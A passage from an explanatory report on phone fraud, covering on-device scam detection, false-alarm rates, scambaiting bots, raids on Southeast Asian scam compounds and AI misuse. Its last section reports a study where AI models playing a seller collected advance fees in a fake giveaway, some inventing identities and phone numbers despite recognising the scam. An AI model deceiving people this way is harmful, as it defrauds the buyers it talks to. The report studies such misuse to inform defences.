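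Other tests examine the voice instead of the words. One looks for traces that speech software leaves in the audio. Another, voiceprint matching, reduces a voice to a set of measurements and compares them with those of recorded criminals. KT, one of South Korea's three mobile operators, added both tests to its service on 30 July 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition*. The National Forensic Service supplied recordings of real voice phishing callers (Financial News, 2025). The version KT launched in November 2026 also analyses the caller's speed and tone (차, 2026, *KT, AI로 보이스피싱 잡는다…고객보호 브랜드 ‘안심365’ 선봬*).

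People are poor at recognising cloned voices unaided, so a reliable test would help. But an artificial voice alone is weak evidence of fraud, because honest businesses use artificial voices for bookings and reminders. The evidence is much stronger if the voice also claims to be a prosecutor and asks about savings.

Since December 2025, the science ministry has had real-time warnings built into Samsung phones and the call apps of KT, SK Telecom and LG U+. Samsung's are on by default, and Edaily puts their adoption at about 84 percent in April 2026, apparently Samsung's own figure for phones with recent software. That figure counts phones with the feature switched on, so it doesn't show how many owners heeded a warning. Take-up of the operators' apps is probably lower. *Samsung Electronics, 3 mobile carriers detect voice phishing in real time* (Kim, 2026) reports that the ministry was still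 encouraging people to use the services in February 2026.

### The objection to listening

Scam-detection software that analyzes calls from unknown numbers also analyzes conversations with doctors, employers and other legitimate callers. Analyzing calls on the handset largely avoids the wiretapping problem that South Korea's phone companies have raised, because the companies never hear the conversation. The country's privacy regulator approved the KT and LG U+ services in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission approved results for prior adequacy review*.

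Voiceprints raised a further difficulty because South Korean law classes them as sensitive personal data, so analyzing them required the scammer's consent (이데일리, *범인 동의 없어도 성문 분석"…AI 보이스피싱 방지 앱 나온다*, 2026). The government used a regulatory sandbox, which exempts a trial from a rule under set conditions. The privacy regulator worked on the design with KT and the forensic service for ten months (박, *AI 보이스피싱 탐지, 대통령상 받았다*, 2026). KT may extract only features that cannot be used to reconstruct the voice, and the comparison must happen on the handset. Other conditions cover leaks, misuse and the rights of the people whose voices are on file.

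LG U+ and SK Telecom later received the same exemption. On 30 July 2026 the science ministry extended it to Samsung and the forensic service, through a fast track for trials that closely match approved ones, ZDNet Korea reported. By September, the services had issued 5,782 "dangerous voice" alerts, by 박's count, or about 14 a day over the 14 months since KT's launch. Police recorded 64 voice phishing cases a day in 2025, and there must be many failed calls for each successful one, so matching catches only a small share of voice phishing calls. The count also doesn't show how many alerts were correct.

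Google introduced Scam Detection on Pixel phones in the United States in November 2024. The feature analyses calls on the handset, except those with the owner's contacts. Owners have to switch it on, and the phone beeps at the start of the call and during it so that the other person knows the feature is on. The beep is fair to honest callers, but it also gives a scammer the chance to hang up or explain the sound away.

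China relies more on the state. In 2021 the Ministry of Public Security launched its National Anti-Fraud Center app, which warns users about calls and texts from suspicious numbers and checks their phones for scam apps. Police also visit people whom their systems identify as likely victims, or call them from a dedicated number, 96110. The ministry counted about 13.9 million face-to-face interventions in 2023, or 38,000 a day. An officer at the door can reach a victim whose conversation with the scammer has moved to an app, but these visits take an enormous amount of police time, and a gang can pretend to be the hotline.

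The app also reduces privacy. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that Chinese police had questioned people after it flagged their visits to foreign financial news sites. A system that detects scams for the police can also show them what people read.

Even in South Korea, some of the data leaves the phone. LG U+ used to train its AI only on call transcripts, but in August 2026 it began collecting original audio from users who consent, partly to improve scam detection, according to 박 (2026), in *[단독] LG유플러스 익시오, 통화음성원본 제한적 수집 …보이스피싱 탐지 고도화*. The person at the other end may still object, even if the user consents.

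### Detecting scams without the personal details

Phones have much less computing power than data centres, so analysing calls on the handset can be less accurate. In *One Size Fits All?*, Wang, Cheung and colleagues (2025) measured the difference using transcripts of real scam calls and ordinary calls in Chinese. They tested four large models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek on the full transcripts, then on versions with personal details hidden in several ways. They also tested two models small enough for a phone, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, on the full transcripts.

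The reported scores are consistent with a test of 100 calls, half of them scams. The last column of the table shows the false alarms calculated on that assumption.

| What the model received | Scams caught | Honest calls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Four large models, full transcript | 94–96% | 0–4% |
| Four large models, names and numbers replaced by labels | 92–100% | 0–12% |
| Four large models, short summary written on the device | 72–78% | 0–2% |
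| Four large models, counts of telltale keywords | 32–98% | 0–100% |
| Gemma 3, full transcript | 98% | 74% |
| Qwen3 with step-by-step reasoning, full transcript | 100% | 42% |
| Qwen3 without it, full transcript | 50% | 10% |

Replacing names with placeholders, so that "Is this Wang?" became "Is this [Name]?", barely reduced the large models' performance, because they could still follow the course of the conversation. Keyword counts don't preserve that course. With only the keywords, Gemini flagged every honest call, and Alibaba's large model missed two thirds of the scams.

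The researchers' software replaced the personal details it found with labels, but the software that checked the transcripts worked the same way, so it would probably miss the same names. Even without names, a transcript can reveal an illness or a debt.

The small models raise too many false alarms to be useful on a real phone. However, they had no special training for this task, and Wang and colleagues blame a shortage of labelled recordings. Samsung got its recordings from the state, so its model is probably much better than these two. The large models' results are less reassuring than they look, because a model that flags none of 50 honest calls could still flag up to about 6 percent of honest calls overall.

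### False alarms across a whole country

Suppose 40 million South Korean phones each check one call a day from an unknown number. If one in 200 people who answer a scam call agrees to pay, as in the earlier profit example, the 64 victims a day come from about 12,800 answered scam calls. Suppose the software catches 90 percent of them, or 11,520.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of warnings that are correct | One false alarm per phone every |
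|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2.4 million | 0.5% | 17 days |
| 1% | 400,000 | 2.8% | 100 days |
| 0.1% | 40,000 | 22% | 2.7 years |
| 0.01% | 4,000 | 74% | 27 years |

A warning can be worth giving even if most warnings are wrong, because a false one takes a few seconds of the owner's time and doesn't require a bank employee to make a call. But people may learn to ignore warnings. Someone whose phone has wrongly flagged three insurance calls in a year may dismiss a fourth warning that correctly flags a caller posing as a prosecutor. False alarms on 0.1 percent of honest calls seem a sensible target, but a developer would need to test about 3,000 honest calls without a single false alarm to be reasonably sure of meeting it.

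Phones could identify scam numbers more reliably by combining their results. Suppose each phone sends its operator a flag but no audio, and the operator suspends a number if at least five of the first ten phones it calls flag it. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, an honest number would be suspended about once in 40 million times if the errors were independent, while a scam number would almost always be suspended. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a debt collector or a bank's own fraud team says much the same thing in every call. Operators would therefore need a list of such callers to exempt.

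### Calls that the software does not hear

Samsung's warnings cover incoming calls in its own phone app. The Qingdao gang would have avoided them because its victims called the gang. A caller can also avoid them by telling the victim to save the number as a contact or move the conversation to Telegram.

Samsung is working to close the last of these gaps. 김 reports that code in a test version of its software lists 14 third-party apps, including KakaoTalk, LINE, WhatsApp and Telegram. If the owner agrees, the phone would analyse calls in those apps too, check for known scammers' voices and detect voices altered by AI, all on the handset. The feature should arrive with the Galaxy S27 in early 2027. A gang that tells the victim to buy a second phone could choose a model without it.

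A warning can also help after the call ends. Samsung plans to urge owners to delete any app they installed within a few hours of a suspected scam call, or that somebody installed remotely, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Enhances Galaxy Security with Advanced Preemptive Blocking*. That would help against the apps that reroute calls to the gang, even if the victim ignored the first warning.

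Many victims will ignore a warning during the call because the scammer is still talking to them. Volunteers who heard the acted fake-prosecutor call were least suspicious just before the questions about money. A scammer can also tell the victim in advance that thieves have tampered with the phone and that it may show false alerts. LG U+ has added a family-protection alert to its call app. The alert may work better if it brings in a relative whom the scammer has not prepared.

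### Bots that waste a scammer's time

Once software has identified a scam call, the phone's owner could hand it to a bot that plays a gullible victim. Basta, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 such calls in *Game of Phones*, 100 each with GPT-4, Mixtral and DeepSeek. The same model played both sides of each call. The scammer tried to get payment card details, and the bot gave out invented ones as slowly as it could.

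On every turn, each side chose one of ten tactics. The scammer might create urgency or offer reassurance, while the bot might stall or ask questions. Both could see how well the tactics had worked in the last 20 calls. A call ended when the scammer had the full card details, hung up or reached 50 turns. The scammer gained points for getting information and for leaving an unproductive call early, and lost points for time spent.

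The DeepSeek bot did best, winning 59 percent of its calls and keeping the scammer talking for 42 turns on average. An earlier DeepSeek bot that didn't learn from past calls lasted only 23 turns. The GPT-4 bot won 51 percent of its calls and the Mixtral bot only 12 percent, so the scammers won 59.3 percent of all calls. They obtained full card details in 11 to 24 percent of calls, depending on the model, so most of their other wins presumably came from hanging up.

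Basta and colleagues also calculated the Nash equilibrium for each model, the mix of tactics at which neither side could do better by changing only its own. DeepSeek's bot came closest to its equilibrium, asking counter-questions 70 percent of the time when the equilibrium rate was 72 percent. But no human scammer took part, and one with a daily target might recognise a bot that keeps answering questions with questions.

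The bot costs its operator an estimated 10 to 30 cents a call. If each turn takes 20 seconds, 42 turns last 14 minutes. A human caller who costs the gang $12 an hour, including supervision, would cost $2.80 for that call and could not talk to a real victim during that time. An automated caller would cost the gang about as much as the bot costs its operator, say 20 cents, and the gang could start another copy for the next victim.

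In the profit example with the two bank controls in place, a human call centre earns 10 cents from each real contact, so it would lose money if more than about one contact in 29 were a decoy of this kind. The automated gang earns $2.00 from each real contact and would stay profitable until about ten in eleven were decoys. The figure of about 55 percent from the earlier scambaiting simulation falls between these two thresholds.

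Bots could hurt an automated gang more by collecting information. If a bot played along until the caller named an account for the "safe" transfer, the receiving bank could freeze that mule account before a victim paid into it. The phone would need strong evidence of a scam before handing a call to a bot, though, since a false alarm would leave an honest caller talking to a machine.

### When the scam caller is automated too

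The owner's phone checks each call, so checking costs almost nothing. If scam calls increased tenfold, nobody would need to hire more staff. With that increase, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the share of warnings that were correct would rise from 22 to 74 percent.

The gang can vary its script just as easily. Because the detector runs on every handset, a gang can buy one, play thousands of versions of a call to it and keep those that raise no alarm. Samsung can change the model in an update, but the gang can then repeat the tests. A detector on a company's server would be harder to test because the company could notice the repeated attempts, but the phone would have to send the conversation to that server.

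The caller can change the story but still has to get the victim to move money and usually to keep quiet about it. A detector that recognises those requests should therefore stay effective longer than one that recognises the story. The gang could still evade it by making the request in a text message after a harmless call.

Voiceprint matching works against human callers because they can't easily change their voices, and a recording from one case can expose the same caller in the next. An automated gang can generate a new voice for every call, so there is nothing to match. If it uses a commercial stock voice, adding that voice to the list would also trigger warnings on calls from every honest business that uses it. The test for synthetic voices would still apply, but developers would have to retrain it as speech software improves.

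If 84 percent of the people a gang calls have the warning feature, it catches 90 percent of scams, and half of the people it warns hang up, the number who agree to pay falls by 38 percent. The share who hang up is an invented figure. With the two bank controls already in place, the warnings turn the human call centre's profit of 10 cents per contact into a loss of 69 cents, while the automated gang still makes $1.21. If everyone who was warned hung up, the automated gang would still make 41 cents per contact, entirely from people whose phones had not warned them.

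## Policing call centres across borders

The controls described so far apply to payments, phone numbers and handsets in the victim's country. The callers are usually abroad, and police have chased them from one country to another for about twenty years. A raid raises a gang's contact cost, but it ends the business only if the police also reach the people who own it.

### From Taiwan to Southeast Asia

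The fraud took its modern form in Taiwan around 2000, when gangs began calling people about lottery prizes and later posed as police and prosecutors. As Taiwanese police and banks became stricter, many gangs moved their callers to Fujian province in mainland China. Taiwanese police had no authority there, the callers could work in Mandarin, and there were far more people to defraud. By 2006, gangs based in China were also calling South Koreans.

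In 2009 Taiwan and mainland China agreed to fight crime jointly and return each other's suspects. The gangs then rented houses in the Philippines, Malaysia and Cambodia, and eventually as far away as Kenya and Spain, and kept calling mainland China over the internet. Chinese police brought back 561 suspects from abroad in 2016, as Gong (2017) reports in *Statistics*.

Many of these suspects were Taiwanese, and Beijing and Taipei both wanted to try them. Beijing, which regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, argued that the victims and evidence were on the mainland. Taipei argued that its own courts should try its citizens. In April 2016, Kenya put 45 Taiwanese on planes to China, including some whom a Kenyan court had acquitted, and Taipei accused Beijing of abduction.

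Malaysia sent 20 Taiwanese suspects to Taiwan that same month. Police there had no evidence to hold them and released them on arrival, which caused an outcry in Taiwan too and helped Beijing's argument. Malaysia sent its next group to China. In December 2017 a Beijing court sentenced 85 people from the Kenyan cases, 44 of them Taiwanese, to prison terms of up to 15 years.

These prosecutions probably did little to reduce fraud in China. Losses fell by 10.9 percent in 2016, but Chinese police said the drop in cases came in September and credited cooperation between banks and police that had begun three months earlier. The 561 suspects were also few compared with the nearly 7,700 gangs that police broke up that year.

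Over the next few years, compounds replaced the rented houses. Casinos in Cambodia, Laos and the border areas of Myanmar already took online bets from Chinese gamblers, and UNODC (2024), the UN's drugs and crime office, describes how illegal operators added fraud and crypto laundering to that business. Cambodia banned online gambling in 2019, and the pandemic then left casino owners with guarded buildings and few customers. Closed borders also kept out Chinese workers, so recruiters lured people from other countries with false job offers.

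*A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries. Survivors described walled sites, some larger than 500 acres, with armed guards, supermarkets and brothels. Managers typically took workers' passports, made them work 16 hours a day or more, and beat, fined or sold those who missed their targets. One Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day.

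### Jurisdiction, evidence and local protection

When a caller in Cambodia defrauds someone in Seoul, the bank records are in South Korea but the scripts and phones are in Cambodia. South Korean police can't search a building there without the Cambodian government's help. Formal requests for that help, known as mutual legal assistance, can take months, and a gang can wipe its phones in minutes. Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens, so a second citizenship can protect a gang leader from extradition.

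Catching someone at a desk isn't enough for a conviction. Prosecutors have to connect a particular worker to a particular victim, usually through messages or payment records, and show who gave the orders. Taiwan had to release the suspects from Malaysia because the victims' statements were in mainland China. UN News (2026) reports that prosecutors and investigators from several countries visited a raided scam centre in Phnom Penh with UNODC officials in December 2025 and discussed legal assistance, extradition and asset recovery.

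The gang may also know that a raid is coming. Survivors told OHCHR that managers hid them or moved them to other buildings beforehand, and some had seen police officers collect payments inside the compounds. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, found that operations on this scale need high-level political protection. It reports that officials in Cambodia, Myanmar and Ukraine have at times acted as licensors, closing operations that lacked the right connections. A raid can therefore remove a protected gang's competitors.

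The people who protect scam gangs can also be their landlords. Reuters found that a gambling business controlled by a powerful tycoon owned a compound in O'Smach, a Cambodian town on the Thai border, that gangs used for scams and human trafficking (*Cambodian tycoon was landlord to Chinese scammers and human traffickers*, The Star, 2026).

### Northern Myanmar, 2023

China had a strong reason to act against the scam compounds across its southern border, and much influence there. In Kokang, a Chinese-speaking district of Myanmar, a few families ran the government, the militias and the scam centres. On 27 October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armed groups attacked the Myanmar army and its local allies, and listed eliminating scams among its aims. China did little to stop the attack, and the alliance captured the district's capital in January 2024. According to China's Ministry of Public Security,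 authorities in northern Myanmar handed over about 41,000 suspects during 2023.

Chinese courts then tried members of the ruling families. In September 2025 a court in Wenzhou sentenced at least 28 people, by OHCHR's count, for their part in the Kokang scam operations. The court sentenced eleven of them to death, and China executed them in January 2026. OHCHR also reports that a Chinese court convicted traffickers in September 2025 of killing ten people who had disobeyed the operators or tried to escape.

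This campaign is the best example of a government closing an area to the gangs and punishing the people who ran it. But it depended on a war, on China's influence over every side in that war, and on the winners being glad to hand over the local rulers. South Korea or Britain could not reproduce those conditions in Cambodia. The campaign also left the compounds on the Thai border, hundreds of kilometres to the south, operating.

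### The Thai–Myanmar border, 2025

In early 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, internet and fuel to the scam compounds around Myawaddy, a Myanmar town across a river from Thailand. About 7,000 people left the compounds in just over two weeks that February, roughly 2 percent of the workforce that OHCHR cites for the region.

The operators got around the internet cut with Starlink, the satellite service run by the American company SpaceX. In October 2025 Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the largest compounds, and detained more than 2,000 people. SpaceX announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres. A company can repeat this every month without sending anyone to the border, though the gangs can buy new terminals.

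OHCHR cites observers who consider many such raids performative, because the centres promptly reopen or move and recruiters soon replace the workers who leave. Sanctions on the centres' local protectors did not stop the business either. In December 2023 the United States, Britain and Canada sanctioned leaders of the militia that controls the area, and the European Union followed in October 2024. In September 2025 the United States sanctioned nine more people, who were still operating under the militia's protection in the nearby town of Shwe Kokko.

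### South Korea's repatriations and the Prince Group

In August 2025 a young South Korean man was found dead in Cambodia with signs of torture from a scam compound, which angered the South Korean public. In October the government flew 64 of its citizens home from Cambodia on a chartered plane, most of them as suspects. They were about 6 percent of the 1,000 or so South Koreans who the country's national security adviser had estimated were working in Cambodian scam centres.

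South Korean police credited the repatriation and a new joint response team, launched in September, with a fall in phone fraud. Between the four weeks before the team's launch and the four weeks after it, voice phishing from China fell by about 25 percent, and newer kinds of phishing from Cambodia and the rest of Southeast Asia fell by about 32 percent (Jang, 2025, *Police Report Decline in Phishing Crimes Starting October*).

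The repatriated suspects came from Cambodia, so their removal can hardly explain the fall in fraud from China. The response team answered more calls to its hotline and blocked more suspicious numbers, which would have affected gangs everywhere. A week-long public holiday in early October probably reduced the figures as well. Only the seven-point difference between the two falls suggests a cause specific to Cambodia, and it is small enough to be ordinary monthly variation.

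The United States and Britain aimed their action that month at owners and their money. The United States, in coordination with Britain, sanctioned 146 targets linked to the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. American prosecutors charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, and seized 127,000 bitcoins, which OHCHR values at $14 billion. The company has denied wrongdoing. In November South Korea imposed its own sanctions on 15 people and 132 entities linked to scam operations, its largest single sanctions package.

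The $14 billion bitcoin seizure equals nearly four months of the Mekong region's scam revenue, which one estimate puts at $43.8 billion a year. The seizure's value overstates what victims had paid, because part of it reflects the rise in bitcoin's price since the coins were mined or bought. Even so, no raid has taken a comparable amount. Cambodia reported in November 2026 that, after action at 972 sites, it had frozen a little over $300 million in bank accounts and property worth hundreds of millions more.

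Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China in January 2026, although it was American criminal charges that had made his case international. The United States now has the money, while China has Chen and whatever he can tell investigators about the rest of the network. Each country would need the other's help to use both in one trial.

### Cambodia's claim to have finished the job

In March 2026 Cambodian lawmakers passed a law with sentences of up to life in prison for running scam operations. In late August the government declared that it had completely eradicated large-scale scam operations. ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the official figures from July 2025 to 20 August 2026. Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026) gives later figures from the same government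 commission, also starting in July 2025.

| | Up to 20 August 2026 | Up to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 624 raided out of 793 investigated | 972 |
| Foreigners sent home | 58,266 | 23,760 |
| Suspects in pretrial detention | 3,477 | 5,032 |

The number of foreigners sent home cannot have fallen, so the two figures must count different things. The August total may include people who left without a formal deportation, but neither report explains the difference. According to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026), the government has not published a full list of the sites it raided, so outsiders can't check the other rows either.

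The number of sites is more informative. Even if the later figure includes every place the police investigated, they added at least 179 locations in the about ten weeks around and after the announcement. The claim about large compounds could still be true if the new sites were small, such as flats and villas.

Michael Brosowski of Blue Dragon, an anti-trafficking charity in Vietnam, told the Associated Press that calls for help from people trafficked to Cambodia had fallen drastically but had not stopped. Mark Taylor, an anti-trafficking consultant who used to run a programme in Cambodia, also told the AP that he saw credible signs that significant operations and recruitment were continuing. The fall in calls is the better evidence of change, since the charity has no reason to flatter the government.

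Cambodian police have arrested few people at the top of the scam business. They detained nearly 30,000 suspects up to August and sent about one in nine to pretrial detention. But according to The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026), they had arrested hardly any of the well-connected people whom the United States has linked to the scams, apart from Chen and Li Xiong, another businessman whom Cambodia extradited in 2026. Police had also revoked the licences of 18 casinos, which at least costs the owners of the buildings money.

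### Where the operators went

UNODC concluded in July 2026 that law enforcement had displaced the gangs but not dismantled them. According to *Crime gangs snare more than $88bn in scams in Asia-Pacific, says UN* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, gangs have moved from countries such as Myanmar and Laos to East Timor, Pacific island states and parts of Africa. UNODC describes the gangs as "jurisdiction shopping" for places with weak regulation. Some of this movement would have happened without raids. A UNODC official told Euronews (2025) that the spread reflected both natural growth and a hedge against future disruption.

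A scam centre is easy to move because it needs little more than a building, an internet connection and a way to launder money. A network can send one experienced manager to a new country and hire or traffic the rest of the staff there. Police have followed the gangs to some of these places. Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, published by a UN crime research institute, reports that an operation coordinated by INTERPOL led to 651 arrests in 16 African countries and recovered $4.3 million, or about $6,600 per arrest.

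Estimated losses have kept rising during the crackdowns. UNODC put them at $18 billion to $37 billion for East and Southeast Asia in 2023, and at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025 for the same region plus Australia and New Zealand. The two added countries can't account for the increase, because that would require losses of more than $1,500 per person there. Better estimates may account for some of it. The raids may have slowed the growth, but these figures give no sign that they reversed it.

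### Workers whom the police treat as offenders

Many of the people police find in a raid are trafficking victims who have also defrauded others. International standards include a non-punishment principle, under which states should not prosecute trafficked people for crimes they committed as a direct result of being trafficked. The ASEAN countries of Southeast Asia wrote the principle into their trafficking convention, and in June 2025 two of their regional bodies issued a guideline that specifically covers online scams.

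OHCHR interviewed 19 scam-centre survivors, and many described arrest or immigration detention after their release, fines for overstaying a visa, and bans on returning to the country. One had to write a statement, on a police translator's instructions, that nobody had abused him. Charities in Thailand helped 34 people arrested after they left scam centres, some of whom spent years in detention. In July 2025 a court in Chiang Rai cleared eight of them of charges that included human trafficking.

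Account restrictions can also affect these workers. Gangs at some compounds forced people to open bank accounts or hand over existing ones, and used the accounts to receive stolen money. One Thai woman still faced criminal charges over her accounts after her rescue. The penalties for mules described earlier are based on the assumption that the holder chose to lend the account, so people need a review procedure that lets them show they were forced.

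It is difficult to tell coerced workers from willing ones. Some recruits knew that the job involved fraud, and anyone caught in a raid has a reason to claim otherwise. Under the international definition of trafficking, a worker's consent doesn't count if the recruiter used deception or force. OHCHR found that most of those who expected to commit fraud did not expect captivity and violence. Investigators can check whether a worker held their own passport, could leave the site and was paid.

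Punishing these workers also damages the cases against their managers. Survivors can identify the people who gave orders and explain how the gang divided the money, which phone records may not show. Some survivors told OHCHR that they received immigration penalties even after cooperating with prosecutors, which gives other workers a reason not to cooperate. In OHCHR's survey, 70 percent of survivors wanted to work abroad again, often with debts to repay, so recruiters may be able to reach them a second time.

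### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The United Nations adopted a Convention against Cybercrime, which covers hacking and online fraud, in December 2024, partly to speed up the exchange of evidence these cases depend on. Countries that join must keep a contact point open at all hours, be able to quickly order companies to preserve data, and help one another with evidence and extradition. For phone fraud, preservation orders may matter most, because a phone company or messaging service could save the records while the formal request for them is still in progress.

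The UN Cybercrime Convention is not yet in force. According to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, 96 countries have signed it, not including the United States, but only three of the 40 needed have ratified it. In January 2026 governments also failed to agree on rules for the meetings that will oversee it, mainly because they disagreed about the role of civil society groups. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, argue that these groups need a real voice because the treaty will affect privacy, free expression and fair trials.

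Some governments already want to add to the convention, and a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol. China has proposed that firms providing advertising, technical support or payment services could be liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using them. That would cover many of the businesses that phone fraud gangs depend on, but "should have known" could also make honest small providers liable. Russia's draft goes much further. It includes offences such as extremism and a clause covering any other serious intentional harm done through computers.

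The convention doesn't need a new offence for AI scams. It defines crimes without reference to particular technologies, so defrauding someone with a cloned voice is already fraud. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand all want evidence of a gap before adding offences. A more basic limit is that the treaty binds governments, so it can help speed up a slow police force but will do little where officials protect the compound or a militia controls the territory.

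### Raids on an automated gang

The gang in the earlier example contacts 190,000 people a month. If a caller costs $12 an hour and each contact costs $2, a contact takes ten minutes, so the gang needs about 160 callers working 200 hours a month. It also needs desks and beds for them, and guards if it holds them by force. An automated gang that contacts as many people might need only a handful of staff in a flat.

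Automation also reduces what a raid costs the gang. With the two bank controls in place, the human call centre makes about $19,000 a month. If replacing each caller costs $1,000, a raid costs it $160,000, more than eight months' profit. If the automated gang loses $10,000 worth of equipment, it makes that back in less than a day, since it earns about $381,000 a month.

Police would also find the automated gang much harder to locate. Satellite images can show a walled compound, and much of what outsiders know about compounds comes from workers who escaped or called for help. A gang without captive workers has no such sources. Amerhauser and Goodwin describe Nigerian networks in South Africa that link cells of up to six people, and they expect crackdowns to push Southeast Asian gangs towards smaller, scattered sites. Automation would make that easier, since a small cell could then reach as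 many people as a compound.

A small automated gang needs less political protection because it has no large building to hide. It can avoid paying bribes and set up in almost any city. This could sometimes help the police, since a gang in Seoul or Madrid is within reach of a force that will act on a tip, while a gang in a militia's territory is not.

If AI lets gangs use fewer workers, the clearest benefit would be less forced labour, though this may happen slowly. UNODC expects gangs to adopt AI agents that find and persuade victims with less human help. But in July 2026 it also reported that recruiters were advertising for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and other European languages, which current models handle well. Lucente points out that nobody has systematic evidence of how widely criminals use these tools. Gangs have also charged families ransoms, some of $30,000 or more, so some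 gangs may keep holding people they no longer need as callers.

Scammers who automate their calls still need just as many bank accounts. At the ratio in the South Korean prosecution described earlier, the 100 payments a month in the example would require about 225 mule accounts. Most of the account holders live in the victim's country, as do the brokers who recruit them and the collectors who carry cash, so local police can arrest them without asking another government for help. Each arrest may lead police to the next person up the chain.

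If victims pay in crypto, the gang can do without most of those accounts, but somebody still has to turn the coins into money the leaders can spend. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) describes criminal groups in the region moving into services such as payment platforms, which leave fewer traces than smuggled goods. Such a platform may serve many gangs at once, which makes it a better target than any one call centre. The United States has sanctioned the Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, and Cambodia later revoked its licence. Seizing the 127,000 bitcoins likewise required no raid on a compound, and the owner would have lost just as much if software had made every call.

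## What AI companies and voice-cloning services can be made to do

A gang that automates its calls needs a language model to choose the words and speech software to say them, and it can rent both from companies. Governments already make banks and phone companies check who their customers are, watch for abuse, cut offenders off quickly and share reports, and some governments also make them cover part of victims' losses. Governments could put the same duties on companies that sell AI models and cloned voices. A company that hosts a model is better placed to spot scams than phone companies, which say they aren't allowed to listen to calls, because it has to process every word the model reads or writes.

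### Ten models in a delivery-fee scam

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested whether models that companies host online would carry out a small scam to the end. The scammer offers a free item on a site such as Facebook Marketplace, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, told each of ten models to play the seller of a free patio set and collect $70, or $35 with the rest due on delivery. Squire did not try to get around the models' safeguards.

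The same model also played four types of buyer. The credulous buyer needed only a payment address. The progressive buyer also wanted a delivery date and stable terms, and the cautious buyer wanted some reassurance, such as paying half later. The guarded buyer wanted a sign that the seller was a real person who could be found again. Each model had 30 conversations with each buyer, for a total of 1,200 across all models, and no money changed hands.

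The buyer agreed to pay in advance in 737 conversations, or 61 percent, usually by the third turn. The table shows how each model's 120 conversations ended.

| Seller model | Weights | Buyer paid in advance | Model refused or warned the buyer | Model agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left, or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | downloadable | 104 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3 | downloadable | 102 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
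| Kimi K3 | downloadable | 99 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | downloadable | 92 | 0 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | closed | 90 | 0 | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | downloadable | 89 | 0 | 12 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | closed | 78 | 0 | 41 | 1 |
| Muse Spark | downloadable | 58 | 55 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 25 | 7 | 88 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | closed | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run the model without going through its developer. The six models with downloadable weights got the money in 76 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for the four closed models. The closed models varied widely, from none of 120 conversations for Grok to 90 of 120 for GPT. A company can evidently keep its model out of this scam, but some had not done so.

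Refusals are a poor measure of how safe a model is. Opus refused or warned in only seven conversations, but in most of the rest it dropped the advance fee and let the buyer pay on delivery. Sonnet and GPT also did this with nearly every guarded buyer, but they took money from most other buyers.

The guarded buyer paid in 50 of 300 conversations, compared with at least 227 of 300 for each of the other three buyers. Some sellers persuaded the guarded buyer by inventing an identity. Kimi gave this buyer a made-up phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid each time. In 472 conversations, the seller's reasoning or messages showed that it recognised a possible scam. It still took the money in 133 of them, often after reasoning that it was an honest seller.

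The 61 percent rate is weak evidence of how many people would pay, because the buyers were models that knew they were in a simulation, and a gullible simulated buyer makes the seller look skilful. The rate probably doesn't apply to fake-prosecutor calls either. An instruction to pose as a prosecutor is suspicious in itself, whereas an honest seller might also ask for a delivery fee in advance, and nothing in the chat shows whether the patio set exists. The models Badhe tested did worst when they posed as the police or the tax office.

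The cost figures are more useful. Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment. Four of the downloadable models cost less than half a cent per payment, while Opus, which was paid least often of the models that took part, cost about 13 cents. The earlier profit example assumed ten cents per contact for an automated gang, which looks too high for text. Phone calls would cost more because they need speech software and airtime, but no realistic price for tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, would make a $35 theft unprofitable.

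### How much a model helps with planning

Squire measured whether a model would do a scammer's work, while *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) measured how much useful advice a model gives someone planning a fraud. Mai, Gausen and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built the second test with police and policy experts.

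Mai and colleagues tested fourteen models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of a company's chief executive. They set up 1,674 runs, with 20,088 questions in all. In each run, a model answered twelve fixed questions, two for each stage of the crime from planning to reaching more victims. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 6. On the usability scale, 1 meant a refusal, 2 generic information and 4 material that a criminal could use immediately.

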